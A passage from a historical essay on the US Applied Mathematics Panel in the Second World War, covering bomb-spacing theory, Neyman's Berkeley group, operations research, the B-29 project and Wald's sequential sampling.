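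One of its tables, in the National Defense Research Committee's report, is for a ship 50 feet wide and 300 feet long. A bomber attacks across the ship with eight bombs, and the standard deviation is 100 feet for the aiming error and 15 feet for the scatter. The chance of at least one hit is 32 percent with no spacing between the bombs and 71 percent with a spacing of 40 feet, a little less than the ship's width. If sinking the ship takes at least four hits, a single bomber does best by dropping all its bombs together, which succeeds 18 percent of the time. Five bombers attacking separately do best with a spacing of 30 feet, which gives them an 82 percent chance of sinking the ship.

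At Berkeley, Neyman wrote the theory for several hits on several targets in May 1943. That August, Eudey checked the tables empirically, and Fix examined a practical mistake. American bombsights aimed the first bomb in a string at the target instead of the middle one. In the ship example, with bombs spaced 40 feet apart, this mistake reduced the chance of a hit from 71 to 47 percent. The true loss was probably smaller, because crews could aim the middle of a string only by feeding the bombsight false data, which made it less accurate. In December, Emma Lehmer proposed a simplified rule for spacing the bombs.

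The full tables were useless at an air base because a problem usually fell between the tabulated values of six quantities. In work for the Armament Laboratory, the Panel's researchers noticed that the chance of a hit changes very little near the best spacing, so they accepted any spacing that gave at least 99 percent of the best chance. Within that tolerance, a single formula covered most ship-shaped targets. The researchers put it on a circular slide rule, which the Panel distributed to operations analysts and others.

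Planners also did not need to know the aiming error precisely to choose a good spacing. In one set of examples, a planner who thought the error was half its true size lost at most 5 percent of the chance of a hit by choosing the wrong spacing. The error mattered much more in deciding how many airplanes to send. For a 90 percent chance of at least one hit with four-bomb strings, three attacks were enough if the standard deviation of the error was 100 feet, but eight were needed if it was 200.

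By the time the tables were ready, strong German defenses had forced American heavy bombers to attack in formation. J. D. Williams wrote that the Panel was slow to take up formation bombing, partly because it had too little information from the services and partly because it wanted to finish its work on strings. It cut back the work on strings in 1944. The theory was still useful for attacks on bridges and for low-level radar attacks on ships. In the ship attacks, a Princeton spacing rule based on the theory raised the chance of a hit by about 25 percent over the obvious choice of spacing bombs one ship's width apart.

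### The end of Neyman's contract

The Panel's final volume on statistics lists Neyman's contract with the others but gives neither Weaver's reasons for ending it nor Neyman's side. Weaver found Neyman difficult, but that does not explain why he ended the contract when he did.

Report dates suggest that the Berkeley contract ran until about the end of the war. Between 16 February and 20 March 1945 the laboratory produced five progress reports on bomb damage, at least one for the Joint Target Group, which studied targets for the Army and Navy. Four more memoranda, all written under the Panel's contract, date from September. Princeton's last reports date from October. If Weaver ended the Berkeley contract early, he either did so very late in the war or let the laboratory write up its results afterward.

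Neyman's way of working was probably one source of trouble. As a student he had tried to learn from his teacher Serge Bernstein to concentrate on "some 'big problem'". In 1928 Pearson thought they had found a good general method for making tests, but Neyman was not satisfied because it had no fully logical basis, and he kept working until he found one in 1930. In 1937 Pearson, a close friend who by then edited a journal, rejected Neyman's main paper on estimation as too long and too mathematical. These habits produced some of the most important statistics of the century, but they would have irritated an administrator who wanted a usable answer quickly.

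This is a conjecture about Weaver's reasons, and considerable evidence counts against it. Neyman had spent years on practical work in Poland, including agricultural experiments and surveys for a social research institute. His laboratory produced charts, a simplified rule and a machine as well as theory. Five reports in less than five weeks is not slow, although one of them was on a general mathematical model of fire raids. The surviving output fits a quarrel over priorities or manners better than a failure to deliver.

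### Leadership, distance and theory

Neyman's position made such a quarrel more dangerous than it would have been elsewhere. At Columbia, Wallis dealt with clients and the Panel, and Wald could work on mathematics without pleasing Weaver. At Princeton, Wilks delegated the bombing work to J. D. Williams and sat on the committee himself, so he could settle most difficulties in person. At Berkeley, Neyman was the best mathematician, the manager and the only senior statistician, and nobody on his staff could easily have replaced him in dealing with the Panel.

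Distance made this worse, since Columbia was in the same city as Weaver's office and Princeton was a short train ride away, while a trip from Berkeley took several days. Wilks wrote that all three bombing groups worked closely with the services' own researchers, Princeton's most of all. The Panel lent members of all three to military offices as consultants, which helped Berkeley the most. Neyman also found his own collaborators. In December 1944 he and Jacob Bronowski, who was working for Britain's Ministry of Home Security, completed a paper on how to measure the vulnerability of buildings to fire raids.

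The groups in the East also produced theory, and Berkeley's theoretical approach could give results sooner than a method meant to save labor. Both Berkeley and Princeton worked on clearing minefields with bombs. Neyman's group at Berkeley delivered its summary report, which relied on a mathematical theory of bomb patterns, in April 1944. Princeton's labor-saving stencil experiments led to a report in August 1945. The most general theory from any of the groups, Wald's sequential analysis, was developed at Columbia in answer to a client's practical question.

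## How officers and academics worked together

An officer who knew the Navy's firing tests raised with Wallis the question of stopping a test early. The Panel depended on conversations like this because officers knew a great deal that was secret or had never been written down. It brought officers and academics together in several ways, but apparently had no standing arrangement to pair one officer with each study.

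### Who spoke for the client

The National Defense Research Committee's volume on the Panel's statistics ends with a list of the projects that the services formally submitted, 18 from the Army and 30 from the Navy. Each entry has a number and a subject but no officer's name. Army requests went through the War Department's liaison officer for the NDRC, and Navy requests through the Navy's own research office, before reaching Irvin Stewart's office at the OSRD. The War Department's liaison officer therefore handled requests from the whole Army and was not a partner in any one study. The services may have named contact officers for particular projects, but the list doesn't show that they had to.

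A fixed pairing would have suited the work badly. The Army's project OD-179 and the Navy's project NO-280 both sought statistical help with tests of rocket propellant, so two clients needed much the same answer. The 48 projects were also only about half as many as the studies that came directly from the services, so either one request often led to several studies or some requests skipped the formal route.

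Samuel Wilks wanted to thank the people in military offices who had given the statistical groups information and advice, but decided there were too many to name. The groups had dealt with six NDRC divisions and about a dozen military offices.

Officers also changed posts often. Nine Army officers in turn held the Army's one seat on the NDRC, and five Navy officers held the Navy's. The average Army representative therefore served less than a year. A mathematician who relied on a single officer might have had to explain the problem again to a successor halfway through the study.

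### The technical aide as interpreter

The Panel's technical aides provided most of the continuity. The final report lists ten, though some, like Wilks, had other duties. Williams describes them as intermediaries who interpreted the project for both the researchers and the client. They also linked the researchers to government funding.

Aides could do this job because they could follow the mathematics, had clearance to read secret reports, and could visit both the researchers and their clients. Clients could not give the researchers instructions, but an aide supervised the researchers' contract, so a professor had good reason to listen when the aide explained that an answer was no use to the Navy.

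An aide could pass on only what the client's office knew, and the office sometimes knew very little about the war theaters. Aides also could not supply numbers that nobody had measured, so for the study of fighter guns, experienced officers agreed on ranges for the unknown quantities.

The Panel sometimes lent a researcher to the client, which avoided the need for an interpreter. Members of the three bombing groups served as consultants in seven military offices, including the proving ground command at Eglin Field, the Navy's air intelligence group and the analysis division of the Twentieth Air Force. Some stayed for a few months and others for nearly two years. A consultant working in the client's office could see which questions were urgent before anyone had written a formal request. Weaver limited the final report to formal studies and left out general consulting, so it probably understates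 how closely some academics and officers worked together.

Officers and academics also divided the work of testing. In 1944 the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was developing bombs that would steer themselves toward a target's heat. The bureau ran a series of flights, including some near St. Louis and Nashville, to measure the heat that targets gave off. The Princeton group analyzed the readings to assess how reliable the targets' signals were and how well the competing devices performed.

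### Complaints on both sides

When Mina Rees recruited researchers for the contract groups, she found that they disliked solving other people's problems. In his 1946 foreword, Weaver praised the leaders of the contract groups and the technical aides for their "selfless willingness" to do so, which suggests he did not take it for granted. Rees could not order anyone to take a problem. Williams thinks she succeeded largely through charm and a talent for making people feel they were valuable members of a team.

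Howard Aiken, who headed the Navy's computing laboratory at Harvard, did not need to persuade anyone, because he was both a mathematician and a naval reserve officer and his whole staff was in the Navy. When Grace Hopper arrived on 2 July 1944, expecting to join a codebreaking group, Aiken pointed at the Mark I and asked for a set of coefficients by the next Thursday. He later made her write the machine's 561-page manual against her wishes. The laboratory grew from fewer than a dozen people to almost forty and completed 23 reports for the Bureau of Ships in less than two years.

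Aiken's laboratory had a narrower job than the Panel, since most of the laboratory's clients already knew which calculation they wanted. The Panel's clients often needed help working out what to ask, and an order would not have produced that help.

The officers' views are harder to recover. Weaver invented their best-known complaint, the one about Professor X, so it is evidence only of what he thought officers were saying.

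There is better evidence that British officers had doubts early in the war. Appleton (2019), a reissue of a lecture that the physicist Edward Appleton gave to Britain's mechanical engineers, recalls that people soon realized that scientists "could be practical and keep secrets". Scientists learned that officers had something essential to contribute, even to technical discussions of new weapons. Appleton called the partnership "happy and productive", but he was a senior government scientist urging his audience to continue it after the war.

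### Scientists on a commander's staff

Operations research brought scientists much closer to officers than the Panel did. It began in Britain with radar. According to Kjeldsen, an air defense exercise in July 1938 showed that radar could detect aircraft but that the system fell far short of what the defenses needed. The head of the radar research station proposed immediate research into how people used the equipment, rather than how well it worked. By the summer of 1941 the Royal Air Force was placing research groups throughout its commands, with members including physicists, chemists, biologists, engineers and mathematicians.

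Kjeldsen, following the historian Eric Rau, argues that operations research came to the United States despite Vannevar Bush. Bush knew of its value from early 1941. His London office was in touch with the British groups, and H. P. Robertson and the architect J. E. Burchard had brought home a British group's data on bomb damage. But an analyst who advised a commander on tactics would have crossed the boundary Bush had drawn between scientists and officers, and would probably have been under an officer's orders.

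The boundary was a problem because scientists who never saw a weapon in use could not easily learn why it was failing. The British had created operations research to solve it. Bush said the services could have operations research groups if they recruited and ran them themselves, but the services had trouble finding the scientists.

#### The Navy's antisubmarine group

One of the first requests came from Captain W. D. Baker, who headed the Atlantic Fleet's antisubmarine warfare unit in Boston. On 16 March 1942 he wrote to the Navy's research coordinator that he could not tell the commander in chief how many hours aircraft had flown on patrol, how many submarines they had sighted, or how likely an attack was to succeed. His officers could analyze a single attack, but they were too few and lacked the mathematical training for anything more complex. He added that the NDRC had "no facilities for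 operational analysis". He wanted ten scientists, five to keep statistics and five to analyze them, and he quoted a British memorandum that recommended recruiting "gifted mathematicians, lawyers, chess players".

John Tate, the physicist in charge of the NDRC's division for submarine warfare, supported Baker despite Bush's view. The NDRC paid for the group through a contract with Columbia University, the same kind of contract that later funded Wallis's group. The physicist Philip Morse led it, and about half its members were mathematicians. It started work in April and issued its first memorandum, about searching for submarines, on 1 May, less than seven weeks after Baker's letter.

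Most of the group moved from a university to Washington that summer to join the headquarters of Admiral Ernest King, commander in chief of the fleet. Other members went to naval bases around the Atlantic, where they could read operational records and help plan new operations. Field work took more than half of the group's effort in its first year and more than a third over the whole war. Members rotated between the bases and Washington, so the people working on theory had usually seen the problem in practice.

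The group's work on the German acoustic torpedo, which steered toward the noise of a ship's propellers, shows what this position made possible. The group's members pieced together the weapon's probable design from prisoners' statements and other intelligence. They persuaded an NDRC laboratory to build a replica of its controls, worked out how it would respond to various decoys, and helped the Navy test them at sea. By the time the Germans had the torpedo in full production, Britain and the United States were producing a simple countermeasure, and the torpedo hit only one or two destroyers a month. The group's members thought well of their own work, and the naval crews and laboratories deserve part of the credit. But a mathematician in a university could hardly have gathered the intelligence, commissioned the replica and arranged the sea trials.

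In return, the group came under Navy control. In July 1943 Tate signed a directive, approved by King, that made the group part of the Tenth Fleet, the command responsible for antisubmarine operations, and required all its work to go through that command. The directive was meant to prevent "wasted and conflicting efforts", which it blamed on analysts who sent out information that the command had not checked. This is probably a more accurate example of military irritation with scientists than Weaver's imaginary officer. The complaint was that the scientists were talking to too many people, not that they were impractical.

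#### The Office of Field Service

After Bush relented in October 1943, the new Office of Field Service sent staff to study problems in the field and help units train with and use the OSRD's equipment, according to Gross and Sampat. In January 1944 it took over the Navy's group, which remained its largest.

Under the new arrangement the analysts were civilians on contract to the OSRD, which lent them to commanders. Bush kept control of their employment but not of their work. Most of the scientists under the OSRD stayed in universities and industry, so the change did not destroy his system, as he had feared it would.

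### Training analysts and sending them out

Kjeldsen reports that Weaver's Panel and other parts of the NDRC began their own programs to train scientists for operations research while Bush still opposed having it in the OSRD. The Panel also had good connections with the field through two of its members, Robertson and Philip Morse.

Historians often count the training program among the Panel's great successes, and they may well be right, but Kjeldsen does not say how many people the Panel trained or how they compared with analysts who learned on the job. The mathematician Barkley Rosser recalled that generals and admirals thought operations research was wonderful and were convinced that it was mathematics, which is one sign of demand.

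The Panel also helped train military personnel. Its projects included a textbook on aerial gunnery for the Army Air Forces, a course for the Navy on quality control and sampling, and a review of how naval aviation taught gunners to use their sights.

Some analysts learned their trade in a contract group, sometimes with little preparation. In *Mentors and Early Collaborators*, Lehmann (1993) recalls that in the summer of 1942, when he was a graduate student in pure mathematics at Berkeley, Griffith Evans told him he would be more useful to the war effort in physics or statistics. Lehmann chose statistics, which he had never heard of, because he disliked physics.

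After one semester, Lehmann found the subject messy and its assumptions arbitrary, and he decided to go back to pure mathematics. Before he could say so, Dorothy Bernstein, an instructor who had come to the same conclusion, asked to leave her post. Jerzy Neyman offered Lehmann some of her duties and a raise. Neyman soon went away for three weeks and left Lehmann to lecture to a course he was still taking.

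In 1944 Neyman recommended Lehmann to the Twentieth Air Force, which was forming an operations analysis section. Lehmann spent the next year on Guam, sharing a tent with the statistician George Nicholson and Joseph Hodges, another of Neyman's students. He had first heard of statistics about two years before the posting, but he already knew the kind of problem he would meet because he had worked in a group that studied bombing for the Air Forces. He went back to Berkeley in 1945 and wrote his thesis during the following academic year.

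Such postings took people away from the contract groups. Neyman gave up two of his students while his laboratory was still producing reports for the Panel.

### Speed, data and independence

The dates on reports show roughly how quickly each arrangement worked. The table compares the Princeton group's reports on the heat-seeking devices with the monthly summaries of antisubmarine operations that Morse's group wrote in its first months.

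| Group | Period the data cover | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | March 1944 | June 1944 |
| Princeton | 25 April 1944 | August 1944 |
| Princeton | May 1944 | September 1944 |
| Princeton | 31 May to 24 June 1944 | November 1944 |
| Navy's group | May 1942 | 5 June 1942 |
| Navy's group | June 1942 | 16 July 1942 |
| Navy's group | July 1942 | 18 August 1942 |
| Navy's group | August 1942 | 16 September 1942 |

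Princeton took between two and five months to judge the reliability of new instruments, while the Navy's group took less than three weeks to produce a monthly summary. The Navy's group had the easier task, since a monthly summary is mostly counting. But even a simple count would have taken a university group longer, because it would first have had to ask the Navy for the records.

Access to records was the clearest advantage of working at headquarters. By the end of the war, the Navy's group was receiving about 1,600 reports a month on average. It used punched cards to record the details of attacks, so an analyst could answer a new question by re-sorting the cards. Gross and Sampat credit the OSRD as a whole with close links between researchers and users, but this fits the Navy's group much better than it fits the Panel, which got much of its information secondhand.

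The Panel had more independence than the Navy's group. Its executive committee could decline a request, and its own office decided who received its reports. Under the Navy group's rules of October 1944, the head of a division on King's staff ranked the jobs by importance and controlled the distribution of reports from the central office. The group's analysts could start studies without a formal request, and those on loan to other commands had the right to consult the group's director on scientific questions.

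These rules let a naval officer keep an unwelcome report from circulating. But King evidently wanted the group's advice. In August 1945, when it had about seventy scientists and cost some $800,000 a year, he asked the Secretary of the Navy to keep it in peacetime at about a quarter of that size. The secretary agreed two days later.

Morse's analysts and the Panel's researchers remained civilians, while other scientists joined the armed forces. The Army and 31 scientific societies surveyed scientists after the war, and Delo (1948) reports the results in *Scientists in Uniform, World War II*. The societies sent out 134,598 questionnaires and got back 69,350, of which 15,157 came from people who had served in uniform.

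About 30 percent of them had served in jobs that made excellent technical use of their training, while the services had made poor use or no use of it for 37 percent. Mathematicians ranked fourth from the bottom of the nine fields. Among 5,283 civil and mechanical engineers who compared their military service with their civilian work, 75 percent rated the use of their skills as excellent in civilian work, against 34 percent in uniform.

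Only about half of the recipients answered the questionnaire, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The engineers had also mostly chosen their civilian jobs. The survey therefore can't show how a mathematician on Guam would have compared with one at Princeton, but it suggests that Bush was right to keep most scientists out of uniform.

The services made poor or no use of the technical skills of 48 percent of drafted scientists, compared with 23 percent of those commissioned directly. Differences in age and education probably explain part of the gap, but scientists commissioned directly were also more likely to have been recruited for a particular job. Hopper's posting worked out well because Aiken had asked the Navy for women officers to fill scientific posts.

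Respondents made 4,083 recommendations for a future war. About four fifths were for better assignment and supervision, and only a fifth were for keeping scientists out of uniform.

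## The B-29 project: a large study its client only partly wanted

Most of the Panel's studies answered one question for one office. In 1944 the Panel took on a much larger project, AC-92, which tried to work out how the Army Air Forces should use the B-29, the new long-range bomber intended for the war against Japan. The project needed air crews, an observatory and psychologists as well as mathematicians. Weaver was disappointed in the end, because the Air Forces wanted the experiments but not the analysis meant to make sense of them.

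### A bomber without settled tactics

Engineers at Wright Field asked four manufacturers for preliminary designs in January 1940. The first bids disappointed them because none adequately covered gun controls, armor or leakproof fuel tanks, according to DVIDS, the American military's media service. The B-29 program eventually cost more than the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

The B-29's crew worked in pressurized compartments so they could fly very high. A revolving gun turret was difficult to pressurize, so the designers made the turrets smaller and had the gunner aim them from inside the cabin. This made it harder to hit a moving target, according to Google Arts & Culture, so an analog computer had to correct the gunner's aim.

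Production went badly. General Henry Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, visited factories in Kansas in January and March 1944. After the second visit, he found conditions "so chaotic" that the program lacked organization and leadership, according to *Part 2*, a DVIDS article on the production troubles. Workers made thousands of design changes, often on the production line as they discovered faults. Factories in four states built the airplane, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that corrections were difficult to carry from one plant to the next. This was also a problem for researchers, since the results of a test on one B-29 might not hold for another.

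On 10 April 1944 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, adopted the basic plan for bombing Japan. B-29s flew their first combat missions that summer, before anyone had settled how they should fight or even what formation was best for a group of bombers. Bombers that fly close together can protect one another and drop a denser pattern of bombs, but they are also a better target for antiaircraft guns.

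The Air Forces had two years of experience with older bombers over Europe, but the B-29 flew higher, faster and farther, and its gunners used a different system. The Panel also could not learn much from the B-29's combat records, because hardly any existed when the project began.

### The parts of the project

Weaver and his colleagues thought the project required a very large set of controlled studies. Altitude, formation, weather and the enemy's behavior all change together in combat, so it is hard to tell which caused a loss or a miss. In a controlled test, researchers can change one factor while holding the others steady.

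The largest part of the B-29 project was a long series of experimental flights near Alamogordo, New Mexico. The University of New Mexico ran them under contract, working with the Second Air Force, which trained bomber crews in the United States.

A second set of experiments, at the Mount Wilson Observatory in Pasadena, California, used model bombers with lights in place of guns. Researchers measured the patterns of light with photocells to learn how a formation's firepower depended on the guns its airplanes carried.

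Light can stand in for bullets because both spread out with distance in the same way. If a gun fires *n* rounds a second, and the scatter of its fire has a standard deviation of *σ* (an angle, in radians), then at distance *r* the number of rounds passing each second through a unit of area at the center of the pattern is

*n* / (2π*σ*²*r*²)

A gun firing 13 rounds a second with a scatter of 0.005 radians puts about 2.5 rounds a second through 100 square feet at 600 yards, and about a quarter as many at 1,200 yards. The brightness of a lamp whose beam has the same angular spread also falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, so lamps could represent the guns on model airplanes. A photocell placed where an enemy fighter would be measured the combined light, which represented the fire of every gun that could point there. Researchers could try a new formation by moving the models and a new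 set of guns by moving the lamps, without risking an airplane.

But a gun, unlike a lamp, has to be aimed ahead of a moving target. A bullet takes roughly three quarters of a second to travel 600 yards. In that time a fighter crossing at 200 miles an hour moves about 220 feet, so the gun has to point that far ahead. The B-29's computer worked out this distance, but the gunner still had to follow the target smoothly and supply its range. A 10 percent error in range would shift the aim by about 22 feet, enough to miss a 30-foot fighter.

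The model experiments therefore measured how much fire a formation could direct at a fighter, while other parts of the project examined how well the gunners and their equipment would perform. The Panel wanted tests of the fire control system, studies with its builder, General Electric, and gun-camera tests at Eglin Field. A gun camera films the target while the gunner tracks it, so researchers can measure his errors afterward. The Applied Psychology Panel, the NDRC's other panel, was to help study gunners' perception and reaction times.

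Mathematicians were to study special problems such as the vulnerability of aircraft and the effect of antiaircraft fire. The Panel also contracted with Princeton University, where Merrill Flood coordinated the project, for what Weaver called "broad analytical studies" on subjects such as the effectiveness of bombing and a general "economic" theory of bombing. These studies were to connect the other parts of the project.

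*The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* gives the fullest account of the project, drawing on Weaver's January 1946 report, *Comments on a General Theory of Air Warfare*. The account includes no results for the individual tests, and it is much better evidence of how the client received the work than of its findings.

### Why the parts had to run together

Weaver "steadily and stubbornly" insisted that the researchers work on all the parts at the same time. He argued that they could not design one test properly without knowing how its result would fit with the others, or interpret a result until they had considered it with the rest.

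To illustrate his point with an invented example, suppose the Air Forces are considering removing some of a bomber's guns so that it can carry 7 tons of bombs instead of 5. With all its guns, the bomber has a 3 percent chance of being lost on each mission, so it flies about 33 missions on average before it is lost. With fewer guns, the chance of loss is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

| Bomber | Tons per mission | Chance of loss per mission | Tons dropped before it is lost |
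|---|---|---|---|
| All guns | 5 | 3% | 167 |
| Fewer guns | 7 | 4% | 175 |
| Fewer guns | 7 | 5% | 140 |

Deciding whether to remove guns requires both a gunnery test to show the danger and a flight test to show the benefit. If airplanes are scarce, the lighter bomber is the better choice as long as its chance of loss is below 4.2 percent. The gunnery researchers need to know that figure before they start, because a test too rough to distinguish 4 percent from 5 would waste flying time.

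The choice also depends on what the commander is short of. If he has plenty of bombers and little time, he will care about tons per mission, which are 40 percent higher for the lighter bomber in both rows. He will also care about the crews, whom the table leaves out. The Princeton studies were the only part of AC-92 meant to deal with questions like these.

### What the Air Forces wanted

At first the leaders of the Army Air Forces took a real interest only in the New Mexico experiments. They eventually supported the model tests in Pasadena too, but were less enthusiastic about the other parts of the project. Weaver wrote that they were "totally (and in most cases emphatically) uninterested" in the Princeton studies.

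This is Weaver's account, written when he was disappointed. But the pattern is believable, since officers could watch a flight test and judge whether it resembled combat, and the model experiments gave definite results on guns and formations that the officers already knew they had to choose between. There are traces of contact between Pasadena and the units concerned. The Huntington Library's *Bomber Formation Contract* is the catalog entry for a file on AC-92 in the papers of Walter Adams, the director of Mount Wilson. The library lists two related files, one on a bomber unit at Alamogordo and one on the headquarters of XXI Bomber Command, which later flew B-29s against Japan from the Mariana Islands.

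The Princeton studies had no such obvious reader. The Second Air Force trained crews and did not decide how to bomb Japan. Under the April 1944 plan, the Joint Chiefs put the B-29s in a new Twentieth Air Force, whose command system was "radically different" from that of the other air forces, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Quite a few people doubted that the system would work. A general theory of bombing would have involved strategy, tactics, equipment and training, and different offices were responsible for each. This may explain some of the indifference Weaver met, though he doesn't seem to have offered it as a reason.

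### The colonel and the Tactical-Strategic Computer

In his 1946 report, Weaver returned to Leslie Cunningham's theory of combat, which had impressed him in 1942, and asked what a similar analysis could do for warfare in general. He imagined a colonel who has to choose which new radar-guided bombsight to develop. The candidates differ in weight, performance, difficulty of use and development time.

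Weaver wrote that to choose well, the colonel should know how accurate bombing is likely to be, how supplies reach the theaters of war, what the targets are like and what bombs do to them. He should also know how bombardiers are selected and trained, what it would cost to get the same result some other way, and how strong the enemy's fighters are now and will be later. He needs the war plans to know how important time is. Weaver admitted that nobody could know all of this.

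Weaver then imagined a machine, the Tactical-Strategic Computer. An officer would enter the quantities that affect a mission, along with the current assumptions about how missions work, and the machine would calculate how each choice changed the outcome. It might even try every possible combination of choices to find the best. Weaver used the idea to explain how analysis could do for a whole mission, or even a war, what it had done for the choice of fighter guns. He did not call for anyone to build the machine.

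A small version of the colonel's problem can be done by hand. Suppose that one sight will be ready in 6 months and miss by 3,000 feet on average, and another will be ready in 12 months and miss by 2,000 feet. Against a small target, the number of hits is roughly proportional to one over the square of the average miss, so the second sight gets 2.25 times as many hits per bomb. If the Air Forces drop the same number of bombs every month, and the war lasts *T* months from the day of the decision, the two sights do equally well when

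*T* − 6 = 2.25 (*T* − 12)

which gives about 17 months. If the second sight turns out to miss by 2,500 feet instead of 2,000, the figure rises to about 26 months. A colonel who expects the war to end within 17 months should therefore choose the first sight in either case, and one who expects it to last more than 26 should choose the second. Another accuracy test is worth paying for only if he expects something in between. The most important number in the problem is the length of the war, which no test of bombsights could reveal.

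Weaver expected the objection that war is too complicated for this kind of analysis. He answered that officers would make these choices anyway, and that a comparison "has to be made either by analysis, or magic, or blind guess". He regarded appeals to intuition and common sense as "disorganized and feebly intuitive shadows of a real analysis". He said he was only arguing for facing the facts and "pushing analysis to its usable limit".

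He is persuasive about the colonel, who has to commit to a sight long before anyone can use it in combat, but less persuasive about a commander in the field. Instead of relying on magic or guessing, a commander can try a tactic, count the losses and the damage, and change it the following week.

### The case for the Air Forces

Japan surrendered about a year after the project began. To finish in that time, the Panel's researchers would have had to fly the tests, analyze them, and combine the results with half a dozen other studies running at the same time. The theory depended on all of this work, so it could not be finished before the slowest part. The Panel had often taken months over much smaller jobs, such as Princeton's reports on heat-seeking devices.

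Air Forces officers had little reason to wait for results from Princeton, because they could get help more quickly from other scientists. From 1943 Edward Bowles, an MIT engineer and consultant to the Secretary of War, worked on fitting air tactics to new equipment, and late in the war scientists sat beside generals in Washington and took part in planning, according to American Heritage. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, writes that Bowles worked with two engineers from the Douglas Aircraft Company, Arthur Raymond and Franklin Collbohm, to improve the B-29 campaigns using operations research. Bowles knew of the Panel, since Weaver needed his permission to hire Edwin Paxson, the gunnery expert. The Twentieth Air Force also had its own analysts, including Erich Lehmann on Guam.

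The most important change in B-29 tactics came from a commander, General Curtis LeMay. He took over XXI Bomber Command in January 1945, when high-altitude raids on Japanese factories were producing poor results. On the night of 9 March, he sent about 300 B-29s to burn Tokyo. They flew individually at low altitude, and most carried no ammunition for their guns so that they could carry more incendiary bombs. The raid probably killed more than 80,000 people.

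Daylight raids in formation continued, but for attacks like this one it no longer mattered much which formation had the best defensive fire. LeMay had decided to give up firepower for bombs based on a few weeks' operations and his own judgment of the Japanese defenses, without needing a general theory.

The episode can also be read as support for Weaver. Experiments on guns and formations would never have suggested flying without either. Comparing day with night missions, high with low altitudes, and guns with bombs was the sort of work Weaver wanted Princeton to do. If someone had made that comparison in 1944, the commanders might have seen earlier that they had a choice, although a great many people in Japanese cities would have suffered as a result.

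Still, it isn't clear that the comparison could have been made well. Hounshell writes that wartime methods of analysis were static, in that they could not handle changes within the system they described, and an enemy who adapts is such a change. After the war Paxson led a study of strategic bombing at RAND, a research organization the Air Forces had set up at Douglas Aircraft. The study covered more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs, which is close to what Weaver's imaginary computer was supposed to do.

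RAND's analysts repeatedly had trouble deciding what to maximize or minimize, which they called the "specification problem". The B-29 campaign raised the same problem. Before March 1945 the obvious measure of success was the number of bombs that hit a factory. In the raids on cities it was the number of square miles burned. Analysts could not have determined whether to switch to burning cities by calculating the best tactics for hitting factories.

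## What became of the reports

Weaver argued for a general theory of air warfare in the last part of a volume that the War and Navy Departments distributed, so few people outside the services could read it. Most of the Panel's work ended in documents with similarly few readers, but what happened to them later varied a good deal. Factories were using one set of results before the war ended, while copies of another sat in a box in Wallis's house until about 1980.

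### Memoranda, reports and tables

A contract group usually wrote up a result in its own numbered series. The Panel could then issue it as a memorandum or a formal report under the study's number. For example, 178.1M was the first memorandum from Study 178, and 178.2R was the study's second formal report.

The groups often issued memoranda before formal reports. The Columbia group's memorandum on the best angle for a torpedo attack is dated 1 November 1943, and its formal report on how widely a destroyer should spread its torpedoes followed in July 1944. For Study 178, on minefields, Princeton issued memoranda in April and May 1945, with curves showing what share of tanks would cross safely, and formal reports in June and August. The OSRD numbered most formal reports in an agency-wide series, but it does not seem to have numbered the memoranda.

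Tables for daily use took longer because the theory had to be settled first. The Columbia group reported in July 1944 on how far ahead of a turning ship an airplane should aim its torpedo. The full tables appeared in May 1945, three months before Japan surrendered.

The Panel's last documents were its three volumes in the Summary Technical Report, a set of about seventy volumes that the National Defense Research Committee produced in 1946. Weaver left out the Panel's general consulting, work that would soon appear in journals, and results he thought too specialized to be of lasting interest.

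### Who checked the work

The Panel seems to have checked its reports informally rather than through a fixed system of outside referees, which secrecy would have made difficult because specialists without clearance could not read the papers. Colleagues tested one another's tables, authors revised their papers before the Panel issued them, and sometimes the client could run a trial, as the Navy did with the destroyer off Maine. Such a trial was probably a better test than a referee's opinion, but it was possible only when a crew could measure the answer.

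Mina Rees, Ivan Sokolnikoff and Samuel Wilks formed the editorial committee for the final volumes, and Weaver authorized publication. The authors were eager to return to their own careers and wrote in a hurry. A notice at the front warns that proofreaders have inevitably missed some errors and that the author has not followed the text through to the final page proof. Readers were to send corrections for a master errata sheet. Individual figures from these volumes should probably be used with caution.

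The volume on statistics was marked confidential because some of its chapters were, so the chapters with a lower classification or none were also withheld. The Defense Department memorandum of 1960 ended the classification, but a separate rule limited the volume to readers in the department, and lifting that rule seems to have required a letter in 1966.

### The sampling method leaves secrecy

Wald's answer to the Navy's question about stopping a test early was secret for a much shorter time. His method is simple enough for an inspector with no mathematical training to use. For example, a good batch might have 2 percent defective items and a bad one 8 percent, and the Navy might accept a 5 percent risk of rejecting a good batch and the same risk of accepting a bad one.

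The inspector keeps a running figure, starting at 1, for how much better the results fit a bad batch than a good one. A defective item is four times as likely to come from the bad batch (8 percent against 2), so each one multiplies the figure by 4. A sound item is slightly less likely to come from the bad batch (92 percent against 98), so each one multiplies the figure by 0.94. The inspector rejects the batch when the figure reaches 19, accepts it when the figure falls to 1/19, and otherwise tests another item. The chosen risks set the limit of 19, which is 95 percent divided by 5 percent.

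A clerk can work out the limits in advance, so the inspector only has to count:

| Defective items so far | Accept if the count is still this low at item | Reject if the count is this high by item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | never |
| 1 | 70 | never |
| 2 | 93 | never |
| 3 | 116 | 22 |
| 4 | 139 | 45 |
| 5 | 162 | 68 |

An ordinary test with the same risks needs about 130 items and rejects the batch if six are defective. Stopping at the sixth defect reduces this to about 75 items for a bad batch. Wald's rule takes roughly 80 items on average for a good batch and 60 for a bad one, though a batch of middling quality can take longer to inspect.

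The government initially classified this work as restricted, the lowest grade of secrecy. Wald's original report on the theory was number 1998 in the OSRD's series. Report 1905, on bombing, dates from September 1943, so Wald's probably dates from that autumn. The Statistical Research Group's *Sequential tests of statistical significance* (1944), a ten-page memorandum to the Panel, followed in April 1944. A longer report on applications came later.

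The most likely early readers were the offices that had asked for help with inspection. The Army's Quartermaster Corps, which bought food, clothing and other supplies, had requested statistical advice for its inspection service, and the Navy had requested studies of acceptance tests for ordnance. The method then spread well beyond these offices. Casselman writes that thousands of wartime production facilities used it, "apparently with great success", but he gives no count of his own.

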